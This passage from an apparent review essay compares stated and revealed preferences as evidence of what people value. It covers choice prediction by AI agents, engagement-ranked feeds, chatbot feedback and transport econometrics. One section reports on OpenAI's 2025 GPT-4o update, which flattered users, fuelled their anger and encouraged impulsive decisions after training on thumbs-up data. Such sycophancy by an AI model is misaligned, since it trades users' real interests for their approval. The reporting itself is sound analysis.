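| Her choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| An AI-written description of her preferences | 73% |
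| All 13 of her earlier choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices | 75% |

The agent given the choices beat the agent given the instructions by three percentage points, which is less than half a gamble in 13, though the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two choices from the harder pairs were enough to match the instructions, but two from the easy pairs were not, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

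To see why the instructions did worse, Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each person's preferences based on their 13 choices. An agent given these descriptions did about as well as one given the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while those written by people averaged 239. Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did, and people used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude.

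Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Some surely do, but others may have written down a rule they thought they ought to follow, whereas Claude knew only their choices and could only summarise them. The result also depends on which model writes the descriptions. When the researchers repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its descriptions led to correct predictions only 71% of the time, no better than the instructions people had written.

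The averages hide large differences between people. The choices worked better for 46% of them, the instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Much of the choices' advantage came from people who broke a rule of standard economic theory. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If both probabilities are divided by four, she faces a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. Under the theory, she should still choose the $30, but many people switch.

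Participants could show up to four reversals of this kind. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent with the instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. People who show reversals must describe how they treat small chances as well as how much risk they like.

Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. The test was also hard, because each agent made only 13 predictions and one could beat the other by a single gamble. Even somebody who knew which agent was better in the long run would sometimes have picked the less accurate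 one.

### Later choices as the yardstick

Ellis and Huang scored both agents by how well they predicted later choices. Earlier choices had an advantage under Ajzen and Fishbein's matching rule, because choosing between two gambles is the same kind of act as choosing between two others. Suppose somebody writes "never gamble when I can have a sure thing" and then gambles. Ellis and Huang would count her instruction as a failure, but she may have broken a rule that she still believes in. To find out, they would have had to show her the conflict and ask whether she stood by the rule or the choice.

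The experiment therefore cannot show that choices are the better guide to what people value. Temptation or a wish to look good can make statements and choices diverge, but small gambles involve little of either, and Ellis and Huang leave such cases to future research. An agent that learned from the payroll records of Choi's employees would have predicted very accurately that they would not raise their pension contributions, but most of them thought they were saving too little.

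The model also affects how an agent weighs choices against instructions. The agent with the choices and the agent with the instructions made different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When the researchers gave a single agent both kinds of information, it followed the instructions in 67% of these cases if it ran on Claude and in 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. Two people who supplied identical evidence could therefore get different decisions from different companies' products.

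### A feed ranked by clicks and a feed ranked by answers

On social media, what people say they want and what they do can differ a good deal. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts mainly by predicting *engagement*, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it for two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this ranking with a chronological one. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

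The algorithm amplified angry and hostile political tweets. According to an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets it selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Reading the tweets it selected also made users feel somewhat worse about their political opponents.

Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Both differences are small, though still informative, because Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, and for political tweets this extra time did not come with greater satisfaction. Some users may have said they disliked angry politics because it sounds respectable, although the questionnaire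 was online and there was no interviewer to impress.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and its tweets made readers happier. However, almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

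A real stated-preference feed might be less one-sided. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. This fix seems sensible, but it relies on the researchers' judgement that hostility is bad as well as on what users said they wanted. Nobody used the simulated feed, so we don't know whether people would have stayed satisfied with it.

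A later experiment followed people for two months, covering about 20 million posts and including weekly surveys. One of its rankings gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post extremely often. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), people saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. This ranking did not follow users' stated wishes either, but the result suggests that a platform can remove some of the material that attracts engagement without making people like the platform less.

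### Why more use can mean less satisfaction

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who scroll through posts online. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping he will take it away. The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it fails because, like the host, it sees what people consume but not whether they are glad they did.

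The model divides each user into a reflective self and an impulsive self. While she is interested, each post is worth *v* to her reflective self and costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post she stays interested with probability *q*, so on average she sees 1/(1 − *q*) posts before she has had enough. But each post also has a probability *p* of hooking her impulsive self, and whenever that happens she moves on to the next one without deciding to. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, which cost her *W* each and give her nothing. Putting the two parts together gives

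average posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, and no post hooks her. She sees 10 posts and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. The table shows what happens when the company changes its posts.

| Change | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| Posts hold her interest longer (*q* = 0.93) | 14 | 7 |
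| Posts are harder to stop reading (*p* = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Posts are harder still to stop reading (*p* = 0.83) | 15 | 0 |

A company that counted only the posts viewed could not tell the second row from the third. Both changes raise the count from 10 to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other makes her much worse off. Her reflective self still decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if she expects some benefit. If *p* rises any further, she stops opening it. The company then sees its most engaged user suddenly delete her account after a long period in which every measure seemed to be improving.

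Posts that are hard to stop reading can still be good for the user. If raising *p* to 0.5 also made each post better, raising *v* from 1.5 to 1.7, her net benefit would go up from 5 to 6. Whether engagement is a good sign depends on the kind of content. Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a little other evidence could help a platform tell which kind it has.

The same thing could happen at a hospital that texts its nurses whenever an extra shift is available. If a nurse accepts every shift on impulse, her record will make it look as if she wants more and more work until she resigns.

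The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much scrolling people regret. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues state this assumption openly, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no record of behaviour can supply an assumption of this kind. Sugden might reply that a person who enjoys an idle hour of videos isn't making a mistake just because she would have planned the evening differently.

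### Moral judgements that change within a week

A system that learns from what people say or do usually assumes that their preferences will stay the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including their number of children, the years of life they stood to gain, their past drinking and their criminal record. People judged 60 pairs in each session, with about two days between sessions, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions.

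On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will contradict themselves about a third of the time when asked the same question twice.

Some people were much harder to learn from than others. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked whether that person's models agreed across sessions. They found 147 people who were fairly steady in both their answers and their models, and 153 who were steady in neither. An AI model trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher on average for the unsteady group. For this group, a model trained on one session also got worse over time in three of the four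 sessions tested.

A developer then has to decide which answers to follow. The steadier people relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. The choices look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

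In the study, people who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced their choices, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights they had inferred from the choices. The ratings and weights appear to have differed most among the people who gave the most consistent answers. These people seem to have based their choices on very few features while reporting that several more had mattered.

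The scoring method could have produced part of the gap, so the gap doesn't prove that these people were unaware of what influenced them, like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. Suppose somebody scores her most important feature 3, the maximum, and the other seven 1 each. Her top feature then gets 3 points out of 10, or 30%, even if it accounts for 80% of the weight inferred from her choices. The differences between groups were also only just significant, and they disappeared when people ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words. Somebody can also sincerely care about a patient's children but seldom see a pair of patients where that changes her choice.

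Keswani and colleagues call the inferred weights revealed preferences, but the participants' choices did not affect who received a kidney. The study compared participants' answers about imaginary patients with the reasons they gave for those answers, and both are stated preferences.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Chatbot companies can learn from their users as well as from the raters they employ, because users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

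During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers by several standards, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased it because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several changes made together, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

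OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. In such trials the company looks at thumbs ratings, comparisons between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. It was therefore measuring both what users said and what they did, and neither gave a clear warning. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The timing of the feedback seems to have been at least as much of a problem as the difference between what users say and what they do, because users who rate advice on the day they get it can only judge how it sounds.

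Suppose the nurse comes home after a terrible shift and asks a chatbot whether to resign. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of people who get sound advice press thumbs-up, as do 75% of those who get bad advice that flatters them. A thumbs-up then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 in favour of sound advice, which makes it slight evidence that the advice was bad. A company that trained its model to collect more of them would make the advice worse. With factual questions the ratio is probably well above 1, since users can often tell when an answer has failed. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

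Ratings also depend on things other than the quality of the answers. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gave people matching questionnaires before and after they used a chatbot, asking, for example, whether it would increase their productivity and then whether it had. The paper concluded that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than the chatbot's performance. In *Tailored to you* (2026), users rated a chatbot as increasingly competent over several sessions, whether or not it tailored its answers to them. The study also found no significant difference between users with and without a personalised chatbot in whether they regretted what they had told it or the decisions they had made during the study.

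### Ratings, attachment and regret

An early preference for one chatbot over another may weaken with use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal, and assigned people to versions at random. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

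Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of a friendly chatbot in the long run. But this depends on what people are asked to rate. Participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and that comparison did not change significantly over the weeks. A developer could therefore have relied on first-day ratings of helpfulness, but not on first-day ratings of how engaging the chatbot was.

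Tracking return visits would not have solved the problem. As the warm versions lost their appeal, people became more attached to them. Compared with users of the cold versions, they reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Yet a month of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. A company that took return visits as a sign of satisfaction could mistake attachment for approval, much like the platform in Kleinberg's model.

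In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about regret in ordinary use from 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act in ways at odds with their own values. For example, some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent its words unchanged, and came straight back for the next message. Even the most common type of severe case, which involved false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

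Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. But some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me", and ratings were lower in these cases. People could therefore like this kind of help when they received it but be disappointed after acting on it.

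Some people may really want to hand over decisions of this kind, as the researchers acknowledge, so the high ratings don't prove that users were mistaken. The researchers also couldn't measure how common regret is, because they could read only single conversations and saw regret only when a user came back to the same conversation and mentioned it. If the nurse asks a chatbot to write her resignation letter, the company may get a thumbs-up that evening, but it will probably never learn how she feels about the letter in six months.

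## How can statements and choices be combined in one estimate?

A railway can't learn from ticket sales how many people would use a train that does not exist yet. It can ask people in a survey, but they may exaggerate. Transport economists have therefore fitted single models to both kinds of evidence since about 1990, when Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed a way to do so in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990).

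Sales records also can't show how much travellers care about speed and how much about price if every fast route is expensive. A survey can include a fast, cheap route and a slow, expensive one.

### Shared weights, separate noise

The method uses the choice formula that reward models also use, with one addition. The probability of choosing option *i* is

P(*i*) = exp(μ × V(*i*)) / Σ exp(μ × V(*j*)),

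where V is the option's value, the sum runs over all the options *j*, and μ is the *scale*. A large μ means that choices follow the values closely, and a μ near zero means that they are almost random. The analyst assumes that people weigh cost, time and so on in the same way in both settings, but that their survey answers may be more or less noisy than their actual choices. So both data sets share the weights, μ is fixed at 1 for actual choices, and the data determine μ for the survey.

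In an invented example, an analyst first fits the two sources separately. The survey answers give a weight of −0.04 for every extra 10 cents and −0.08 for every extra minute. Actual journeys give −0.02 and −0.04. The survey weights are twice as large, but in both cases a minute matters as much as 20 cents, which values time at $12 an hour. A survey scale of 2 therefore accounts for the whole difference. The survey answers may be less noisy because real journeys also depend on rain, luggage and missed connections.

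The scale still matters for forecasts. If one train is ten minutes faster than another at the same price, the survey weights imply that 69% of people would take the faster one, and the behavioural weights imply 60%.

Now suppose that only the cost weight differs, so that actual journeys give −0.02 for cost and −0.08 for time. A minute is then worth 40 cents in real life and 20 cents in the survey. No value of μ can reconcile these estimates, because μ multiplies both weights and leaves their ratio unchanged. Since the two sources imply different trade-offs between time and money, the analyst should not pool them, or should at least give each its own cost weight.

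Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere devised a test for this. The analyst fits each source separately, then fits both together with shared weights, and calculates

2 × (L(survey) + L(behaviour) − L(joint)),

where L is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits its data. Sharing the weights always makes the fit somewhat worse, and the question is whether it gets worse by more than chance would explain. With two shared weights and a free scale, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the weights were really the same.

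### Trains and rivers

*Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada) applied the method to a rail route in Japan. Four of its 26 daily trains had better carriages at no extra fare. These trains were always full, so sales could not show how many more people wanted to use them. The researchers asked bus and car passengers how they would travel if there were 13 such trains a day. The joint model predicted about 289,000 extra rail journeys a year, an increase of 5%.

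The survey scale was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the answers were about as noisy as the actual choices. But the two sources seem to imply different values. For business travellers, an hour on the train or bus was worth about 1,500 yen from behaviour, 400 yen from the survey and 560 yen in the joint model. A test using the published log-likelihoods gives 14.3, well above the 5% threshold of 7.8 for a model with four shared weights, so by this test the researchers should not have shared all four.

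The test may exaggerate the disagreement because it treats every choice as independent. The 434 survey choices came from only about 114 people, most of whom answered several questions. If someone dislikes trains for a reason the model omits, that reason affects all their survey answers and their actual journeys. Morikawa and colleagues warn that the usual margins of error are then wrong, and *Combining RP and SP data* makes a similar point about surveys that ask the same person to make several choices.

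*Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams, 1992) found the opposite pattern in Alberta. It compared people's choices between imaginary lakes and rivers with trips that people from the same sample had taken in August 1991. The test did not reject equal weights in the two sets of data, but it overwhelmingly rejected equal scales. An extra kilometre counted four times as much in the real trips as in the survey.

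Nearly every weight in their joint model is about 4.2 times the corresponding survey weight, so the survey supplied almost all the information about trade-offs, and the real trips mainly set the scale. This is weaker evidence that the survey and the trips agree than it seems, because the test of equal weights had only two degrees of freedom and the joint model had more than twenty weights.

### When the test misleads

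Agreement between the sources does not prove that either is right. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, simulated car buyers with preferences they had set themselves, so they knew the correct answer. Their simulated market included an attribute like styling, which buyers care about and which raises the price, but which analysts rarely record. An analyst who ignores it will underestimate how much buyers mind high prices and overestimate what they would pay for other features.

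In one version of the simulations, the survey and the market data both overstated what people would pay, by about the same amount. The test rejected pooling only 12% of the time, roughly the rate expected when both sources are correct. In another version, the two sources had errors in opposite directions. Pooling made the estimate more accurate, but the test rejected it every time.

The test can also reject pooling when the survey and the market reflect the same preferences. It did so in 81% of such simulations when all the buyers chose from the same range of cars. Real sales data are often like this, because everyone who buys a new car in a given year chooses from the same models.

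A joint estimate also leans towards whichever source contains more information, whether or not that source is right. In one simulation, the survey put the amount people would pay for a feature at half its true value. When Helveston and colleagues increased the number of survey choices from 750 to 3,000, the survey's share of the information rose from 41% to 81%, and the joint estimate moved towards the survey's wrong figure. Survey answers are cheap to collect, so researchers could easily give a biased survey too much influence by accident.

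Nurses' employment records have the same gap as the car sales data. If the best-paid wards are also the worst run, and the records omit this, nurses who avoid those wards will seem to care little about money. A survey can avoid this problem by describing two wards that differ only in pay, provided respondents don't assume that the better-paid ward must be worse.

Researchers can also make the choices in a survey more like the ones people make in real life. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) used a phone app to record the journeys of 100 people in Toronto and Montreal, then asked whether they would switch to another form of transport for a similar trip. The app took the travel and waiting times in these questions from the person's own journeys.

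### Answers as clues about the person

What people say they will do can be useful even to an analyst who doubts they will do it. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses such answers to sort people into types. One job-seeker might report a 90% chance of accepting a job at any wage, while another reports 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one. Both may exaggerate, but the wage clearly matters more to the second.

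Méango and colleagues wanted to know how much poor health causes people to stop working. Simply comparing healthy and unhealthy workers could mislead, because people who look after their health may also differ in how long they want to work. In 2016, an American survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and if it was poor. The 2018 survey recorded their actual health and work. The researchers could therefore compare healthy and unhealthy people who had given similar answers in 2016.

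Taken at face value, the stated chances implied that poor health makes people about 24 percentage points more likely to be out of work. The estimates from actual choices were smaller, and using the answers to adjust for hidden differences between people barely changed them. Exaggeration in the answers seems to explain more of the gap than hidden differences do.

This approach needs a weaker assumption than shared weights. The same traits must influence a person's answers and her actions, but her answers need not match her actions. The answers must also capture all the traits that matter, which is hard to check. If the nurse's plans depend on her husband's illness and the questions don't reveal it, the analyst will group her with people who aren't really like her.

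### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Machine learning researchers have arrived at nearly the same formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback to a robot as a choice from a set of options. For a reward function *r*, the probability that a person gives feedback *c* is

P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β × *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β × *r*(*c*′)),

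where *r*(*c*) is the reward of the robot behaviour that *c* corresponds to, and the sum runs over everything the person could have done instead. The parameter β does the same work as the transport economists' scale.

When a person compares two behaviours, the options are those two behaviours. With other kinds of feedback, the options are often less obvious. Somebody who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that she would rather it stood still than carried on with what it was doing. Somebody who tells it not to go into the water could have told it not to move, so it should infer that she wants it to go somewhere. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative, because somebody who switches the robot off has decided not to correct it.

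The formula depends on the analyst's guess about which options the person had. The nurse's choice to work full-time is evidence that she prefers it to part-time work only if her hospital also offers part-time posts. An adviser that wrongly assumed she could have gone part-time would be confident, without evidence, that she prefers full-time work.

The analyst must also assume a noise level, which β sets. Suppose the nurse prefers one of two rotas by one point, and an adviser that initially thinks either preference equally likely sees her choose the first. If β is 1, the adviser should be 73% sure that she prefers the first rota. If β is 3, it should be 95% sure. Her choice doesn't show which value of β is right. The formula also assumes that people are more likely to choose better options, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot justify this assumption.

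### Learning from mixed feedback

Recent work has tested whether several kinds of feedback are better than one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) studied six, including comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) learn a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and "stops", in which a supervisor interrupts the program. They use a separate formula for each kind of feedback.

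They tested the method on simple simulated tasks, using a scale on which random behaviour scores 0 and a program trained on the true reward scores 100. In a grid world with a cliff, a program trained on all four kinds of feedback scored 100, while one trained on stops, the best single kind, scored 84. Averaging separately trained reward models gave a score of 55, partly because each model had its own scale. But in a simulated moon landing, training on demonstrations alone gave a score of 116, compared with 94 for the full mixture of feedback.

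Some of the gain came from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, a single informative kind of feedback often beat a mixture in the grid worlds. In the other tasks, mixtures generally did at least as well as the best single kind.

The program was also given false assumptions about how people behave. Programs with all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of their performance when these assumptions were about comparisons, ratings or stops, but performance fell by half or more when they were about demonstrations. The program had only one demonstration in each grid world, so it could not average out a bad one. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat people's behaviour as a safe way to correct their unreliable answers.

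All of this feedback came from simulated people, and each piece was independent of the others given the reward. But real people's answers and actions often share causes other than their values.

### When an answer and an act share a cause

In the earlier invented example, the nurse's "I would continue" had a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of the hypothesis that she values work for itself. Suppose she also takes an unpaid training course, and that 40% of people who value work for itself do this, compared with 20% of everyone else. The ratio for the course is 2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given her values, the adviser can multiply them:

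1.8 × 2 = 3.6,

which raises an even prior to 3.6 / 4.6, or about 78%.

But many people may both praise work and take courses because their families or managers expect it. Suppose half of those who do not value work for itself are under this pressure.

| People who do not value work for itself | Say "continue" | Take the course | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure | 80% | 35% | 28% |
| Not under pressure | 20% | 5% | 1% |
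| Average | 50% | 20% | 14.5% |

The averages for each piece of evidence are unchanged, so each has the same ratio as before when considered alone. But 14.5% of these people now do both, compared with the 10% that independence would imply. If the answer and the act remain independent among people who do value work for itself, 36% of them (0.9 × 0.4) do both. The combined ratio is then 36 / 14.5, or about 2.5, which lowers the probability from 78% to 71%.

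With a stronger shared cause, the act could add no evidence beyond the answer. Among people who don't value work for itself, 20% would do both if everyone who took the course also said "continue". The ratio would then be 36 / 20 = 1.8, the same as for the answer alone, and the adviser would count the same pressure twice by treating the act as separate evidence.

One remedy is to treat pressure as another unknown and collect evidence about it, for instance by asking what the nurse's family thinks of people who stop working. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002) did something similar for travel in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, using people's ratings of a service to estimate qualities that the choice data did not record. Another remedy is to look for evidence that the pressure could not have produced, such as a course she took without telling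 anyone.

### Correcting answers by past errors

If people's answers have been wrong in a consistent direction, an analyst can correct the next set, which is called *calibration*. The rail study includes a simple form of this. The survey and the actual journeys each had their own constants, which measure how much people favour a form of transport for reasons the model leaves out. Morikawa and colleagues used the constants from actual journeys in their forecasts, and so matched rail's current share of travel almost exactly.

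The correction could not adjust the estimated effect of adding better trains, because only the survey contained information about it. If bus and car passengers had overstated the appeal of these trains by a factor of two, the forecast of 289,000 extra journeys would have been about twice as high as it should have been, even though the model would still have matched current travel perfectly.

A correction based on one kind of question may make answers to another kind less accurate. Experience with questions about payments suggests adjusting people's answers downward. But the share of people who say they would keep working after a windfall is already lower than the share of winners who kept working in most surveys, so reducing it would make the forecast worse.

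Suppose an analyst uses the lottery evidence instead, and finds that 65% of workers say they would keep working if they won and 85% of winners do. She then asks workers about a world in which machines do nearly all paid work, and 40% say they would still look for a job. She could correct this figure in at least three ways that all fit the lottery evidence perfectly.

| Correction | Lottery winners | World with little paid work |
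|---|---|---|
| Multiply the share by 1.31 | 65% becomes 85% | 40% becomes 52% |
| Add 20 percentage points | 65% becomes 85% | 40% becomes 60% |
| Multiply the odds by 3.05 | 65% becomes 85% | 40% becomes 67% |

The lottery data do not favour any one of these over the others. All three may be wrong, because the lottery gap probably has causes that would not carry over, such as the small size of most prizes. An analyst needs to know why people misjudged one situation, not just how large their error was, to ask whether the same reason applies to a new one.

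Calibration also measures statements against behaviour, so it would discount most employees' plans to save more for retirement, even when the question is whether to help them save. Researchers who wanted to calibrate answers against satisfaction instead would have to follow up with people and ask how things had turned out.

### What to ask next

Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot should request whichever kind of feedback it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, taking into account how much of the person's time each kind requires. In their simulations, demonstrations worked best at the start, when the robot was most uncertain, and comparisons worked best later, for settling details. A demonstration rules out many possibilities at once because the person has implicitly rejected everything else she could have done.

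But a demonstration only compares options that start from the same situation. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) includes a proof that comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations, because they can involve any two courses of events. The proof assumes that every answer is correct, which favours questions over observation. Still, it shows what questions can do that observation can't, such as compare the nurse's present life with one she has never had the chance to lead.

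An adviser would learn almost nothing from another month of attendance. If 99% of nurses who value work for itself turn up as usual, and so do 98% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 1.01. The adviser could instead ask the nurse, in private, whether she would take her present job if she had already lived comfortably without one for ten years. Suppose that 80% of those who value work for itself would say yes, as would 40% of the others, whatever they had said or done before. The likelihood ratio would then be 2 for a yes and 1/3 for a no.

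Whether to ask also depends on what the adviser would do with the answer. Suppose it will suggest that she keep her job if the probability that she values work for itself is above 50%. If it ignored the shared pressure and started from 78%, a "no" would lower the probability only to 55%. Its advice would be the same after either answer, so it would see no reason to ask. If it allowed for the pressure and started from 71%, a "no" would lower the probability to 45% and change the advice. Counting the same cause twice would therefore lead the adviser to stop asking too soon.

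Watching what she does is better than asking her when she can try the option and her answer would be mostly guesswork. If the hospital allows three months' unpaid leave, the adviser might suggest taking it. Whether she came back early would be evidence, and she could then answer questions about free time from experience. But a short leave isn't the same as having a permanent fortune, since she would know her job was waiting for her and might worry about the rent.

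## What can surveys tell developers about the values AI should follow?

An adviser with one client can ask her again later or suggest that she try something out, but a company that makes a car or a chatbot has to choose rules for millions of people, most of whom it will never ask. Surveys about driverless cars were an early attempt to find out what the public thinks such rules should be.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

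Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. When people imagined a family member in the car with them, most still approved of sacrificing the passengers to save a larger number of people, but they didn't want to buy a car that would do this. Their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

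These answers are consistent. The first is evidence of what people endorse, since it concerns the right rule for everyone's car. The second is a stated intention about one purchase, and only a weak predictor of what people would buy, because neither car was for sale. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each person is safest if everyone else's car minimises deaths and her own protects her.

That does not fully explain the results, because people should then have welcomed a law that bound everyone. Instead, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Some respondents may have distrusted the government, or admired self-sacrifice only when a person chooses it.

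Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring self-driving cars to sacrifice passengers to save more people could increase deaths by discouraging people from buying the cars. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million ordinary cars cause 100 deaths a year and a million self-driving cars cause 10, or 9 if they follow this rule. If half of a million drivers switch without the law, there are 50 + 5 = 55 deaths a year. If only a fifth switch because of the law, there are 80 + 1.8, or about 82. To predict this, a regulator needs survey answers about what people would buy, even if their answers about morality are better evidence of what they think is right.

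In 2018 Edmond Awad and his colleagues reported results from the Moral Machine, a much larger survey that collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors had to choose which of two groups a car would kill. The researchers varied the groups' size, age, sex and social status, as in a choice experiment. The preferences for saving more lives and for saving the young were among the strongest. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so people spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time.

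Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that visitors could not ask for equal treatment. When they added that option, most people wanted cars to ignore differences such as age, sex and status. The two results can both be right. Suppose a share *y* of visitors always spared the young, and the rest had no preference and picked at random. Then

*y* + (1 − *y*)/2 = 0.745,

so *y* is 0.49. If more than about half of the visitors would have liked the car to ignore age, some of them must have leaned towards the young once they had to choose.

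The forced choices are therefore evidence of how people break ties, and the answers Bigman and Gray collected are evidence of which differences people think a car should consider at all. An engineer needs to know which differences matter before deciding how to break ties. But "treat them equally" is also the most respectable answer and the easiest one to give, and it leaves open whether the car should stay in its lane, swerve or pick at random. A German government commission ruled in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by age or sex, which rejects on principle one of the strongest preferences found in the Moral Machine data.

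### From votes to a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. The two organisations used *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's method in which a language model judges possible answers against written principles, and these judgements help to train it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules the model could not follow, such as one requiring it to report illegal activity.

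A computer sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by

P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B),

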